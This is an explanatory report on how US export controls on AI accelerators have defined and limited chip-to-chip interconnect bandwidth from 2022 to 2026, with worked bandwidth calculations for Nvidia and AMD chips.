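# Chip-to-chip interconnect limits in export controls on AI chips

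## Links between AI chips, and the terms of US export rules

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before sending certain processors abroad. The United States has applied such controls to the most powerful data-centre processors since October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China. Most of the thresholds in the US rules concern how fast a chip computes, but a few provisions concern its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. US regulators set a bandwidth threshold of 600 gigabytes per second in 2022, removed it a year later, and since January 2026 have asked some exporters to report their chips' interconnect bandwidth.

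The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference (running a trained model). Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known examples.

### Why developers link accelerators

Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, describes the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with small operations in between. Training the largest models takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations would take a single A100 about a thousand years.

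Memory is the other constraint. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes if each parameter occupies 16 bits. Nvidia's H200, a more recent GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory in its package, so it takes fifteen of them to hold the parameters alone. Training also fills memory with activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* links this need for memory to Tesla's decision to put stacked memory on its next training chip.

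How much data the chips must exchange depends on how the developer divides the work. Under data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different training examples. After each step, the chips average their gradients (the corrections applied to the model's parameters), which contain one number for each parameter. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, which must combine partial results within every layer before continuing. A developer can also place successive layers on different chips, so activations cross a link only between one chip's last layer and the next chip's first. Large training runs usually combine these methods.

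Splitting matrices is the most demanding of them, so engineers build two kinds of connection. Scale-up links are very fast and connect accelerators within one server or rack. The slower scale-out network joins servers and racks to one another. In a typical server built around Nvidia's H100, each GPU can send 450 gigabytes per second to its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, and 50 gigabytes per second to the rest of the data centre through a network port.

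Suppose a chip has to send one gigabyte to another chip after every 10 milliseconds of arithmetic. The transfer takes about 2 milliseconds over NVLink and 20 over the network port. If the chip can't compute during the transfer, each step takes about 12 milliseconds with NVLink and 30 with the network port, even though the processors are identical. Software can offset part of the delay by having the chip compute while data moves, so real losses are often smaller, but this delay is the basic reason a limit on links can make a chip less useful without changing its computing speed.

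### Dies, chiplets and packages

A die is a single piece of silicon. The lithography machines that print advanced chips expose an area of at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, which in practice limits the size of a die. Designers get past this limit with chiplets, which are dies made to be combined with others. The package is the housing that holds one or more dies. In an AI accelerator, it usually also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

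Links between chiplets in the same package run over very short distances and can be much faster than links that leave the package. Any count of a chip's bandwidth therefore depends on where one draws the boundary between internal and external links. Newer designs that bring optical links into the package make that boundary harder to place.

US rules draw the boundary of a chip differently for computing performance and for interconnect bandwidth. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that exporters have to add up computing performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. The regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages on one board. Four chiplets that each score 1,300 on the US performance measure therefore count as a single device with a score of 5,200, whether a manufacturer puts them in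 one package or mounts them in four separate packages on one board. The definition of interconnect bandwidth that US regulators adopted in January 2026 excludes links to other chips on the same package.

### Bits, bytes and directions

Most mistakes in this field come from confusing bits with bytes, or bandwidth in one direction with the total for both. Network and optical suppliers usually quote gigabits per second (Gb/s) or terabits per second (Tb/s), while the export rules use gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits, so dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A 400 Gb/s network port carries 400 Gb/s in each direction at the same time, while Nvidia's headline NVLink figures add the two directions together.

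The 2026 US definition uses the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate, which is the sum of incoming and outgoing rates across all counted links. Some common figures convert as follows.

| Figure as the supplier prints it | One direction, GB/s | Both directions, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Network port, 400 Gb/s | 50 | 100 |
| Optical module, 1.6 Tb/s | 200 | 400 |
| Optical chiplet, "4 Tb/s bidirectional" | 250 | 500 |
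| NVLink on the H100, 900 GB/s total | 450 | 900 |

Confusing bits with bytes and counting only one direction of a link can partly cancel each other out, which makes the mistakes hard to spot. Entering a 400 Gb/s port as "400 GB/s" makes both mistakes and gives a figure four times too high, because the port carries 50 GB/s in each direction, or 100 GB/s in total. Dividing by eight but counting only one direction gives half the regulatory figure, so a chip that exceeds a limit can appear to pass. On product pages, some suppliers use "bidirectional" for the sum of both directions, and others only to mean that the link works both ways.

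### How a US chip control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Part 774 contains the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips. Its paragraphs .a and .b cover processors, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory exported on its own.

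An exporter first classifies the chip under the list. The classification, the destination and the parties to the sale determine whether there is a licence requirement, meaning that the exporter needs a licence from BIS to ship the chip. If the exporter applies for one, officials judge the application under a licence review policy. Under a presumption of approval they normally grant the licence, under a presumption of denial they normally refuse it, and under case-by-case review they start with no assumption either way. According to the law firm Fenwick, a presumption of denial made refusal almost certain in practice.

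The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) used all three in its October 2023 rule. The rule extended the licence requirement to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the US lists of countries of concern for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Applications for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China, faced a presumption of denial, and most applications for the other listed countries faced a presumption of approval. CSET gave the example of exporting Nvidia's H100 to Saudi Arabia. An exporter would need a licence for any customer, and would probably get one for a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud but probably not for a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

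In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licence review policy but kept the licence requirement. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves exports from the United States to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip stays below a set computing performance and below 6,500 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its main memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Among other conditions, the computing performance shipped to China and Macau is capped at half of what US customers have received of the same product, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies apply more readily when refusal is not the default.

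The destinations that require a licence have also changed. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds it. Before that date, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence for roughly 40 countries, and everywhere in the world for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US.

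### Total processing performance and performance density

Two numbers decide whether a processor falls under 3A090. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed, weighted by the length of the numbers involved:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. This operation, the basic step of matrix multiplication, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on their datasheets. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Weighting by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

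Performance density relates that speed to the silicon that produces it:

**performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

The applicable die area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that it includes the whole area of those dies, with on-chip caches, but not separate memory stacks.

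Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is 156 and TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. Multiplying the datasheet figure by the bit length, 312 × 16, gives the same result without doubling again. The 8-bit rate, 624 trillion operations a second, also gives 4,992. When formats give different results, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion 16-bit operations a second for "sparse" matrices, which have many zeros that the chip can skip, but BIS counts only the dense rate. Dividing the TPP by the A100's die area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 6.04.

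The thresholds below come from the full 3A090 entry as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
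| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS has since amended the regulations around this entry. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a deadline in one of the entry's notes. The November 2026 rule also amends part 774, but two law firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list no new thresholds among its main changes. The four rows therefore very probably still apply, though anyone classifying a product should check the entry in the current code. The January 2026 rule set a separate TPP ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review. An H200, at about 15,800, has more than three times the TPP threshold in 3A090.a.1 but still qualifies for that review.

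The performance density test is meant to stop designers from avoiding the controls with chips just under the TPP threshold. According to CSET, officials wanted to lower that threshold to 1,600, because a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that change alone would also have covered old data-centre chips and gaming cards. Under the density test, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,799 avoids 3A090.a only if its applicable die area exceeds 810 square millimetres, close to the largest die that a manufacturer can print. To avoid 3A090.b as well, it would need about 3,000 square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 avoids the whole entry if its area is a little over 750 square millimetres, and below a TPP of 1,600 the area no longer matters.

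Both paragraphs also depend on whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip that is not falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, it remains in the entry but can use a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces the ordinary licence. CSET's 2023 example is Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which an exporter could send to most countries other than China without a licence, and to China after applying to BIS at least 25 days before shipment.

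### The drafter's question

Regulators who write a limit of this kind must choose a metric that separates the chips they want to control from the rest, and the stage at which to measure it. An exporter can quickly compute TPP from the manufacturer's published peak rate for the finished product. A chip factory often cannot, because it receives a design file from a customer and, as CSET notes, has no technology for screening that file for TPP or performance density. Manufacturers also often disable part of a die during testing and packaging, after it leaves the factory, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the product that reaches the market.

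BIS therefore added a transistor threshold that factories and packaging companies can check themselves. Under a note to 3A090.a, they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption can be rebutted by an approved designer's datasheet, or by a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package if the factory or an approved packaging company vouches for it. Transistor count is a cruder guide to AI performance than TPP, but a factory can estimate it by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its own manufacturing process.

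A limit on interconnect bandwidth appeals to drafters of export rules because it could in principle separate gaming cards from accelerators for training large models, without any inquiry into how a company markets its products. A gaming card mostly works alone and needs few links, while an accelerator needs many. But a designer can lower the bandwidth of an existing chip without changing its computing speed, as Nvidia did with the versions it made for China after the October 2022 rule.

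## How the rules have worded interconnect limits, 2022 to 2026

US officials limited the links between AI chips by letter before they issued a rule. At the end of August 2022, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its data exchange with other chips. About five weeks later, BIS issued a rule applying the same two tests to every manufacturer's chips.

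### October 2022: fast links and fast arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090, which took effect on 21 October 2022. Paragraph .a covered only chips that had both a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories" and a score of 4,800 or more on a measure of processing performance. That measure, which BIS later refined into TPP, multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. At first, exporters needed a licence for these chips only when shipping to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

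BIS wrote separate versions of the speed test for processors that execute instructions, for simpler units such as multiply-accumulate circuits, for analogue units and for any mixture of these. A technical note listed memristors and photonic processors among its examples. The link test was a single clause that did not depend on the medium, so optical links counted the same as electrical ones.

The phrase "have or are programmable to have" covered a chip that shipped with slow links if someone could reprogram it to run them faster. The limit applied to the total rate across all links, so eight slow links counted as much as one link eight times as fast.

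Volatile memories, which lose their contents when the power goes off, did not count toward the limit. The main kind in an accelerator is DRAM, which includes HBM, and excluding it greatly reduced the bandwidth that counted. The 80-gigabyte A100 exchanges about 2,000 GB/s with its HBM but only 600 GB/s with other processors over NVLink. Connections to host processors, network chips and switches counted. On a literal reading, so did a direct connection to flash storage, because flash keeps its contents without power.

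The clause gave no guidance on chiplets. Data passing between two dies in one package goes "to or from" another integrated circuit only if the exporter treats each die, rather than the whole package, as the circuit. BIS first addressed this in January 2026, and only for a different provision.

Exporters had to use the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. They could therefore classify a chip without measuring anything, but the result depended on how the manufacturer presented its figures. Nvidia's A100 datasheet listed exactly 600 GB/s for NVLink, so the A100 met the threshold of "600 Gbyte/s or more" on NVLink alone.

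The same rule added a much broader entry, 3A991.p, for chips that no other entry covers. It applies to a chip that performs 8 trillion operations a second or more, or that has an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more, again excluding volatile memories. Here either figure is enough, so a chip that does almost no arithmetic can qualify on its links alone. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which in 2022 meant a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. For most exporters, 3A991.p therefore affects how a chip is classified but seldom stops a sale.

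### The A800 and H800

3A090 covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could keep a chip out of the entry by making it fail either one. Nvidia did this by slowing the chip-to-chip links. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, a version of the A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 600. The H800 followed in March 2023, with 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900.

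On 3A090's measure of computing speed, the A800 kept the A100's score of 4,992, just over the threshold, and the H800 kept the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia did not have to design a new chip for either version. Each NVLink connection on these processors carries 50 GB/s, so 400 GB/s corresponds to eight active links, compared with twelve on the A100 and eighteen on the H100.

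The clause covered "all inputs and outputs", so PCI Express, which connects the chip to the rest of the server, counted too. It adds about 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, for totals of roughly 464 and 528 GB/s. Both were under the 600 GB/s limit, but the H800 could not have kept ten of its NVLink connections, because their 500 GB/s plus 128 GB/s for PCI Express would have exceeded it.

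### October 2023: BIS drops the link test

A year after the first rule, BIS replaced all of paragraph .a with thresholds for TPP and performance density. The new 3A090 had no transfer-rate threshold. The change took effect on 17 November 2023, so the 600 GB/s test lasted just under 13 months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it made the change after concluding from open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence that some chips not covered by the 2022 entry could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. It wanted to control chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800 and H800 fit that description, but BIS gave no reason specific to the transfer rate in its replies to comments on 3A090 or its explanation of the new parameters.

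One of BIS's replies to commenters contradicts the new text. A commenter had asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how exporters should calculate it over all inputs and outputs. BIS answered that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and that its new technical notes would clarify the matter. The revised entry does not contain the parameter, and its four technical notes cover only computing speed and die area. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, or BIS may have been thinking of 3A991.p, which kept the 150 GB/s test. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, and those who rely only on the replies will misread the rule.

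The surviving 150 GB/s test also became harder to apply. The 2022 notes to 3A991.p required exporters to use the highest transfer rate in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The 2023 notes explain how to calculate computing speed but no longer mention the transfer rate. Exporters can still use the manufacturer's published figure, and probably should.

On a call with reporters on 16 October 2023, officials said they expected the new performance density threshold to capture Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. One official described the threshold as a way to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string chips together to reach similar performance.

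Removing the link test was enough to control these two chips, though, even without the density threshold. Both have a TPP above 4,800, which puts them in 3A090.a.1 at any density, and they had been exempt because of their slower links.

Removing the link test also brought gaming cards into 3A090. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 but no NVLink, and it exchanges data with the rest of the computer at about 64 GB/s. Its slow links kept it out of the entry under the 2022 wording, but the 2023 wording covers it. Exporters can ship it under a licence exception only because Nvidia neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

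Network equipment raised the opposite problem, because a switch has very fast links but does little arithmetic. A commenter worried that the 2022 definition of operations, which included "bit-manipulation operations", could cover the ordinary data handling in a router or switch. BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or its components. It said it would not classify a router or switch as a computer, although the entries for encryption products might cover some of this equipment.

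### April 2025: letters about memory and links

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the approach of the A800. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just outside 3A090.b. But it has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100 and faster memory, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s. The rule didn't limit links or memory, so Nvidia had no regulatory reason to slow down either one.

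On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported that on 14 April the government said the requirement would stay in place indefinitely.

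The regulations allow BIS to require a licence for an export by informing a company individually, without publishing a rule. Trade lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so other companies know the terms only from what the recipients disclose.

According to Nvidia's filing, the government was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. US rules had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since October 2022. They define a supercomputer as a system that reaches at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

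The rules' definition of a supercomputer has no threshold for links. When a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered, BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, connected by a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, but that this was a general description and added no requirement. The April letters used link and memory bandwidth to identify chips for supercomputers, although the definition includes neither.

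The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a more specific case against the H20 in the same week. It argued that the Chinese technology company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of the supercomputer rule. This claim is about one buyer's conduct, so it supports stricter enforcement as much as it supports a limit on the chip itself.

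Other manufacturers faced the same restriction. The controls also extended to AMD's MI308, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Intel told its Chinese clients that some of its chips would need a licence too. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* gives the thresholds from Intel's message, which the Financial Times had obtained. A chip needed a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

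- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 GB/s or more

The limit on the sum prevents a designer from going just under both of the other limits with a chip that has 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,099 GB/s of links, or almost 2,500 in total. A chip with 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of links, and a chip with 1,099 GB/s of links can have only about 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The sum counts a gigabyte per second of either kind equally, which is a rough assumption because suppliers quote memory bandwidth as the peak for reading or writing, while link bandwidth may add both directions together.

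On these figures, the H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth. At about 4,000 GB/s, it exceeds both the 1,400 and 1,700 GB/s limits even without counting the chip's links. The links total about 1,028 GB/s including PCI Express, slightly under the 1,100 GB/s limit.

Intel's thresholds don't quite match Nvidia's description. A chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and modest links would need a licence under Intel's thresholds, but it would not "achieve" the H20's bandwidth. Either the two companies received different terms, or Nvidia summarised a set of numerical limits by referring to its own product. An exporter applying the letters to a third company's chip can't tell which from the public record.

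Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) later reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s. By late July the administration had changed course and signalled that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025).

### January 2026: a definition without a limit

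On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) presented its January rule as the follow-up to that announcement. The rule defined link bandwidth for the first time, as part of its new application procedure, three years after the first comments on the 2022 rule.

For the application, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "interconnect bandwidth" as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of the IC's inputs and outputs", where IC means integrated circuit. This includes connections over "a system peripheral bus", such as PCI Express, but not "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package".

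The 2022 and 2026 rules both count both directions of every link, but they exclude different connections. The 2022 clause excluded volatile memory wherever it was and did not address chips in the same package. The 2026 definition excludes everything in the same package, whether memory or processor. A link between two compute dies in one package therefore doesn't count, even if it carries thousands of gigabytes per second, while a link to an identical die in another package counts in full. BIS also dropped the words "programmable to have" and instead requires applicants to explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch or since earlier shipments.

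The definition of "total DRAM bandwidth" also separates memory from links. It covers bandwidth to DRAM inside the package, such as HBM, and outside it, such as the graphics memory on a gaming card. It excludes bandwidth to remote DRAM, which the chip reaches over an interconnect, if the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. All other DRAM bandwidth counts as memory bandwidth.

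These provisions ensure that exporters count all DRAM bandwidth at least once, but are less clear about whether some of it counts twice. Graphics memory outside the package uses the chip's inputs and outputs, and the only exclusion from interconnect bandwidth is for chips on the same package, so a literal reading counts this memory's bandwidth as both DRAM and interconnect bandwidth. BIS probably meant exporters to count it only as DRAM bandwidth, since the definition of total DRAM bandwidth names it expressly, but an applicant with such a chip would do well to explain its method.

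Applicants for case-by-case review must report five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package DRAM capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Before export, an independent US laboratory must confirm that all of these except power are at or below the reported values. BIS doesn't prescribe a test method for any of them, so an accurate value for interconnect bandwidth depends on the applicant and the laboratory counting the same links in the same way.

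The limits for case-by-case review, 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB/s for total DRAM bandwidth, cover only two of the five. BIS set them just above the products it wanted to include. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so a 10 per cent increase in either would put it over the limit. A chip with links ten times as fast as the MI325X's would still qualify if its TPP and memory bandwidth stayed within the limits.

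Case-by-case review lets officials weigh the interconnect figure when they decide on an application, but BIS did not explain how they should. The law firm summary Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) treats the figure as part of a chip's "baseline performance specifications", which the exporter reports for transparency.

Because the rules limit total DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth, a manufacturer close to the 6,500 GB/s DRAM limit has a reason to connect additional memory through a link and report its bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth. The definitions allow this as long as the interconnect figure includes that bandwidth. Officials would see the higher figure, but the chip would remain eligible for case-by-case review.

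The interconnect figure also helps to identify the product. The 50 per cent cap compares exports to China and Macau with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which BIS describes by the five reported specifications, including interconnect. A version with slower links, made only for China, would arguably be a different product with no US sales, so its cap would be zero. BIS also requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for another China-only chip like the A800, even though the rule does not limit interconnect speed.

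BIS made the January 2026 changes in parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations and left the control list in part 774 alone, so the rule did not move the April 2025 thresholds into 3A090. The new definitions also do not formally apply to 3A991.p, which still uses the older phrase "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and excludes only volatile memories. The same chip can therefore have two different link figures, because a connection between two processors in one package arguably counts towards the 150 GB/s in 3A991.p but does not count towards the January 2026 figure. The November 2026 rule on remote access measures data centres in aggregate TPP, as Holland & Knight explain.

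### Bills in Congress

Two bills would define interconnect bandwidth in statute. The GAIN AI Act would require chip makers to serve US customers before they sell advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final compromise in December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced chips to these countries, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.

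BIS introduced a link test in 2022 and removed it a year later, both times by interim final rule and without first publishing a proposal. If Congress had defined the test in statute, BIS would have needed new legislation to drop it. A statutory definition would make the control more predictable for exporters, but slower to correct if manufacturers found a way around it.

### Older entries and allied lists

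US regulators were limiting data links long before they began to control AI chips. Entry 3A991.a.3 covers microprocessors with more than one port for direct connection to other processors at 2.5 megabytes per second, which is 1/240,000 of the 2022 threshold for AI chips. Almost any modern processor exceeds that rate, and the entry, like 3A991.p, carries only anti-terrorism controls.

Entry 4A003.g covers equipment that combines several computers into a more powerful one through external interconnections with a data rate above 2.0 GB/s per link in one direction. It excludes passive equipment, ordinary network controllers and internal wiring such as backplanes. The 2023 rule kept a licence exception for this equipment when exporters ship it as part of an eligible computer system.

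3A001.a.7 sets a threshold of 500 gigabits per second for the combined one-way rate of the high-speed serial links on programmable chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. A commenter on the 2022 rule suggested that BIS use the metrics in entries like this one, because a programmable chip has no fixed communication or computing capability until someone configures it. BIS considered publishing a practical guide to the calculation but decided to simplify 3A090 instead.

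These provisions differ in units, direction and scope, so their thresholds are comparable only after conversion.

| Provision | What the exporter counts | Threshold as written | Both directions, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A991.a.3 | Each port between microprocessors | 2.5 Mbyte/s | Direction not stated |
| 4A003.g | Each external link between computers | Above 2.0 Gbyte/s, one direction | Above 4 per link |
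| 3A001.a.7 | All serial links on a programmable chip | 500 Gb/s, one direction | 125 |
| 3A991.p.2 | All inputs and outputs, except to volatile memory | 150 Gbyte/s | 150 |
| 3A090.a, October 2022 to November 2023 | All inputs and outputs, except to volatile memory | 600 Gbyte/s | 600 |
| Intel's letter, April 2025 | Input and output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | 1,100 if the letter adds both directions |

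Entries 4A003.g and 3A001.a.7 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export control lists. The European Union and the United Kingdom use the same entry numbers and essentially the same tests. But the United States introduced the AI chip limits on its own. In 2022 BIS promised to replace 3A090 with a multilateral control if an international regime adopted one, and in 2023 it planned to submit the entry to Wassenaar. Agreement on such a control is unlikely because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

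### Density

US rules use density for memory as well as for computing. Paragraph .c of 3A090, which BIS added in December 2024, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one. A stack of HBM3, a recent generation, delivers about 819 GB/s from an area of roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre. An ordinary graphics memory chip is well below 1. Exporters can use a licence exception for some HBM below 3.3, subject to conditions on the buyer and the use.

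Paragraph .c does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. An H200 therefore falls under the processor thresholds, and its memory does not need a separate classification.

None of the provisions above measures interconnect bandwidth as a density. The 2022 and 2025 tests used totals per chip or per link, and the January 2026 definition also produces a total. Applying the performance density formula to NVLink would give about 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre for the A100 and 1.1 for the H100, but there is no threshold to compare these figures with. Chip engineers more often divide link bandwidth by the length of the edge of the die or package, because most external connections leave the chip there. A regulator who wanted a density limit on links would first have to choose between area and edge length, and between the die and the package.

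## How to count a chip's interconnect bandwidth

An exporter calculating a chip's total interconnect bandwidth starts from its datasheet and has little official guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule gave a worked example for computing speed, in which 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, reach the threshold of 4,800. Neither that rule nor the January 2026 rule gives an example for the interconnect transfer rate. The steps below follow the wording of both rules.

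1. Fix the item. Decide whether the count is for a die, a package or a board, and keep to that choice for every figure.
2. List every port through which the item exchanges data with anything else. This includes links to other accelerators, PCI Express, links to a host processor, network ports built into the chip, and memory channels.
3. For each port, multiply the lanes in one direction by the data rate per lane, double the result to cover both directions, and divide by eight to turn bits into bytes.
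4. Decide whether the rates include encoding overhead, the extra bits that a link adds for timing and error correction.
5. Remove the ports that the rule excludes.
6. Add up the rest.
7. Compare the sum with the threshold, and check whether the threshold itself is inside the control. At "600 Gbyte/s or more", a chip with exactly 600 is covered.

### The A100, step by step

The A100 package, in the module version that Nvidia sells for multi-GPU servers, has twelve NVLink links with four lanes in each direction, and each lane carries 50 Gb/s. One direction carries 12 × 4 × 50 = 2,400 Gb/s, or 300 GB/s, and both directions carry 600 GB/s. PCI Express 4.0 adds sixteen lanes at 16 Gb/s, which is 32 GB/s one way and 64 GB/s both ways. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists the same totals for NVLink and PCI Express, along with 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the 80-gigabyte module. Both definitions exclude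 that memory because it is HBM, so the total is 664 GB/s under either one.

The lane calculation is useful even when a datasheet gives a bandwidth figure, because datasheets often don't state whether the figure covers one direction or both. For the A40, a smaller data-centre card, Nvidia (2022) labels the NVLink figure of 112.5 GB/s "bidirectional" but puts no label on the PCI Express figure of 64 GB/s, which also covers both directions. Comparing a link with one whose bandwidth is known can also settle the question. Nvidia describes the 900 GB/s link between its Grace processor and its Hopper GPU as seven times faster than PCI Express 5.0. Since 900 GB/s is almost exactly seven times 128 GB/s, the PCI Express 5.0 figure for both directions, it must also cover both directions.

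The choice of product can matter more than any of this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the server module but only 600 GB/s for the plug-in card. Adding PCI Express brings the totals to 1,028 and 728 GB/s, so a figure for "the H100" is unclear unless the exporter specifies which product it describes.

### Eight accelerators under both definitions

The table applies the procedure to manufacturers' headline rates, in GB/s counting both directions. The last two columns show which packages reach 600 GB/s, the 2022 threshold, and 1,100 GB/s, the figure in the US government's April 2025 letters.

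| Chip | Links to other accelerators | PCI Express | Total, 2022 definition | Total, January 2026 definition | 600 or more | 1,100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 664 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 464 | No | No |
| Nvidia H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | 528 | No | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 1,028 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 1,028 | Yes | No |
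| Nvidia B300 | 1,800 | 256 | 2,056 (by die: over 10,000) | 2,056 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI355X | 1,075 | 128 | 1,203 (by die: over 5,500) | 1,203 | Yes | Yes |
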